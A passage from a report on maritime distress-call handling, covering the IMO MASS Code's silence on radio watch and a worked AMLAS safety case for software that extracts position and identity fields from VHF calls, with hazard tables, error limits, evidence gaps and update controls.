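In May 2026, IMO adopted its first code for autonomous and remotely operated ships, the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*. The code took effect on 1 July for cargo ships under SOLAS, but it is not mandatory. IMO aims to adopt a binding version in 2030 that would enter into force in 2032. Several delegations called this timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036, according to IMO's report of the session that adopted the code.

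The code has chapters on navigation, connectivity, remote operations, and search and rescue, but none on radio, and it does not mention the GMDSS. Because the code only supplements SOLAS, the radio rules in SOLAS chapter IV still apply to crewless ships unless the flag state accepts an equivalent or grants an exemption.

Some provisions affect radio watch. A remote control station should have the means to monitor what the ship receives and transmits, and to communicate through the ship. Remote operators may keep a safe watch from ashore. If the *Marsh Harrier* called MAYDAY near a crewless ship, the voice call should therefore travel over the data link to a person who could answer.

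If that link fails, the crewless ship should enter a fallback state when necessary, such as slowing down or holding its position. The IMO code does not specify who answers channel 16 in the meantime. Software on board could answer, but the code does not authorise it to. One view at the May session was that connectivity needs oversight similar to the GMDSS framework. The committee has since brought in its subcommittee on communications and search and rescue to help with the binding version of the code, so that version may specify who answers.

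The code is firmer about responsibility, requiring every ship to have a human master at all times, who may be ashore if nobody is on board. The master must comply with the SOLAS duty to help people in distress, and the ship must have a plan for doing so. Anyone the ship picks up should be able to talk to the remote centre. The master can so authorise a distress message, but the code doesn't specify how the radio operator's certificate applies to staff ashore.

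Spoken-reply systems would have difficulty meeting the code's software principles, which call for software to be "transparent and explainable" for all decision-making processes. This is easy for a fixed template and very hard for a large language model. The plan for testing the ship's systems should cover incorrect and unexpected inputs, and simulation should not replace full-scale tests. The Korean system described earlier, which was tested in Korean on simulated VHF audio, would need much more work to meet these expectations.

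### A safety case for extracting fields ashore

None of these rules gives a rescue centre a limit on how often an extracted position may be wrong. A safety case can fill that gap. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

The University of York's AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), published in 2021, provides a structure for the safety case. It has six stages: setting the scope, writing safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. At each stage, the developer produces evidence and explains why it is sufficient. If a test exposes a problem, the developer returns to an earlier stage.

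AMLAS suits a speech recogniser such as marFM, whose developer controls the training. It suits a third-party language model less well, because suppliers rarely disclose their training data in enough detail. A developer using such a model has to treat it as an off-the-shelf component and rely on tests and on conventional code around it, such as a check that every digit on the screen also appears in the transcript.

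The use here is deliberately narrow. A watch officer hears a call live on channel 16, and the software fills in a form beside the radio log. It does not rank calls, monitor an unattended channel or send anything. The top claim could be:

> For calls that a watch officer hears live, adding the form does not increase the risk that rescuers go to the wrong place, look for the wrong vessel, stop searching too soon or set out late.

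This compares the new arrangement with the old one, much as the MASS Code compares a crewless ship with a conventional one. The comparison requires measuring how often unaided officers get positions wrong, and no one appears to have published that error rate for marine distress calls.

The hazards follow from the claim.

| Hazard | Possible cause | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Rescuers go to the wrong place | The officer accepts a wrong digit | The caller confirms the position |
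| They look for the wrong vessel | The software substitutes a similar name | The name stays as heard, apart from AIS and DSC records |
| The search ends too soon | The number on board is too low | The software cannot close an incident |
| Two emergencies become one | A second call overwrites the first form | Only an officer can merge forms |
| Help sets out late | The officer stops to correct the form | Dispatch never waits for a complete form |
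| The officer misses another call | The screen takes too much attention | The loudspeaker stays on and the recorder runs separately |

### Requirements for each field

The acceptable error rate on the screen depends on how many errors officers catch:

Highest acceptable rate on screen = acceptable rate reaching rescuers / share of errors that officers miss

Suppose a rescue service will accept one wrong position caused by the software in every 1,000 calls. If officers miss 30% of the software's errors, it can be allowed to show a wrong position in about 1 call in 300 (0.001 / 0.3). If they miss 10%, the limit is 1 call in 100. This threefold difference depends on the officers' performance, so a developer cannot set the software's error limit without an operator trial.

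The limits below assume that officers miss 30% of errors. They are illustrative, and a real service would have to justify its own.

| Field | What the software must do | Wrong values allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Stay within one nautical mile of what the caller said, accept landmarks, and mark missing minutes | 1 in 300 |
| Persons on board | Give the exact number or a blank, and keep conflicting numbers visible | 1 in 300 |
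| Nature of distress | Use the caller's words, without reversing or adding to their meaning | 1 in 300 |
| Ship's name | Show the name as heard, without substitution from a list | 1 in 100 |
| MMSI | Give all nine digits exactly or a blank, and show any DSC number separately | 1 in 100 |
| Call sign | Match exactly or leave a blank | 1 in 100 |

The limits for identity are looser because a DSC alert or AIS can often reveal a mistake. If a small boat has neither, the stricter limit should apply to its name as well.

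The software also needs a limit on blanks, because it could meet a limit on wrong values by leaving the form empty. A service might require it to fill in at least 80% of the details that a trained listener can make out. Developers following AMLAS also set robustness requirements, so every limit should hold separately for weak signals, for each language the centre handles, and for callers who correct themselves.

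### What evidence exists

Published work covers parts of the case, mostly in the middle stages.

| AMLAS stage | Available today | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Descriptions of watch work and of past failures, such as MAIB's report on the Channel disaster | A published hazard analysis for a rescue centre using this software |
| Safety requirements | Radio rules and standard phrases | Agreed error limits for each field |
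| Data | Public synthetic calls, and Fraunhofer CML's hours of real VHF | A representative set of real distress calls with checked answers |
| Training | Public code and data for the Fraunhofer generator | Training records for most commercial language models |
| Verification | SeaAlert's extraction test | Exact scoring on real calls, with blanks and wrong values separate |
| Deployment | The 2022 test in Gothenburg | A published evaluation, and a trial of how many errors officers catch |

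In SeaAlert's noisier transcripts, the human reviewer could not match the location to the stored details in 4 of 48 messages (8.3%), which is 25 times the limit of 1 in 300. Software working from those transcripts could meet the limit only by recognising nearly all of the damaged positions and leaving them blank. Atia and colleagues did not test whether software can do this.

Newer speech recognisers would probably transcribe fewer positions incorrectly, but this does not support the safety case's top claim until somebody tests the complete system on real calls. The argument currently fails at a step before verification, because there is no error rate for unaided officers to compare the software with.

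Some parts of the safety case are easy to support. An engineer can show within a day that the loudspeaker and recorder still work when the software is unplugged, or that the program cannot close an incident. The safety case should rely on these design restrictions as much as possible, because the evidence for them does not depend on a language model's behaviour.

### Keeping the case valid after an update

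A safety case applies to one version of the software, and the rules reflect this to varying degrees. The IMO code calls for an additional survey after major changes, which may include updates that could affect the stability of any software system. Under the AI Act, a substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment. An extraction tool outside both sets of rules could change without anyone having to tell the watch officer.

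The rescue service should therefore control updates by contract. The supplier would have to list every component and its version, including the instructions it gives the language model, and change nothing without the centre's consent. The supplier would also have to renew some or all of the evidence, depending on the change.

| Change | Minimum to repeat |
|---|---|
| New ship names in the vocabulary | Tests with similar names, and with the caller's name left off the list |
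| New instructions for the language model | All field tests on stored recordings |
| New recogniser or language model | All field tests, including recordings the developer has never used, then a silent trial beside the old version |
| New screen layout | The part of the operator trial that it affects |
| New language, sea area or job | The hazard analysis, and the system's status under the AI Act |

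In the silent trial, both versions process live calls, but officers see only the old version's output. Engineers then examine every call on which the two disagree. This comparison will not reveal errors that both versions make, so somebody also has to check a random sample of the calls on which they agree.

Live monitoring cannot replace these tests, because distress calls are too rare. If an update raised the rate of wrong positions from 1 in 300 to 1 in 100, a centre that hears ten spoken distress positions a week would need about 30 weeks to have a 95% chance of seeing even one error. One error would also be weak evidence that the rate had risen, since a version still at 1 in 300 has a 63% chance of producing at least one in the same period.

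Routine traffic can reveal problems with an update sooner. Ships often state their name and position in ordinary calls, and AIS shows their actual position. If a centre's receivers picked up 200 such positions a day, software could compare 900 of them with AIS in less than five days, using transcripts made without AIS data. Routine callers are calmer than people on a sinking boat, so good results would not show that the update is safe for distress calls. However, a sudden rise in errors would be a reason to withdraw it.

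The centre should also decide in advance when to stop using a version of the model. It should suspend a version after one confirmed case in which a wrong value on the screen sent rescuers to the wrong place, until somebody has found the cause. The centre can go back to the previous version only if it is still available. A model that runs on the centre's own computers can stay installed for years, but the supplier of a rented model may already have withdrawn the old version.
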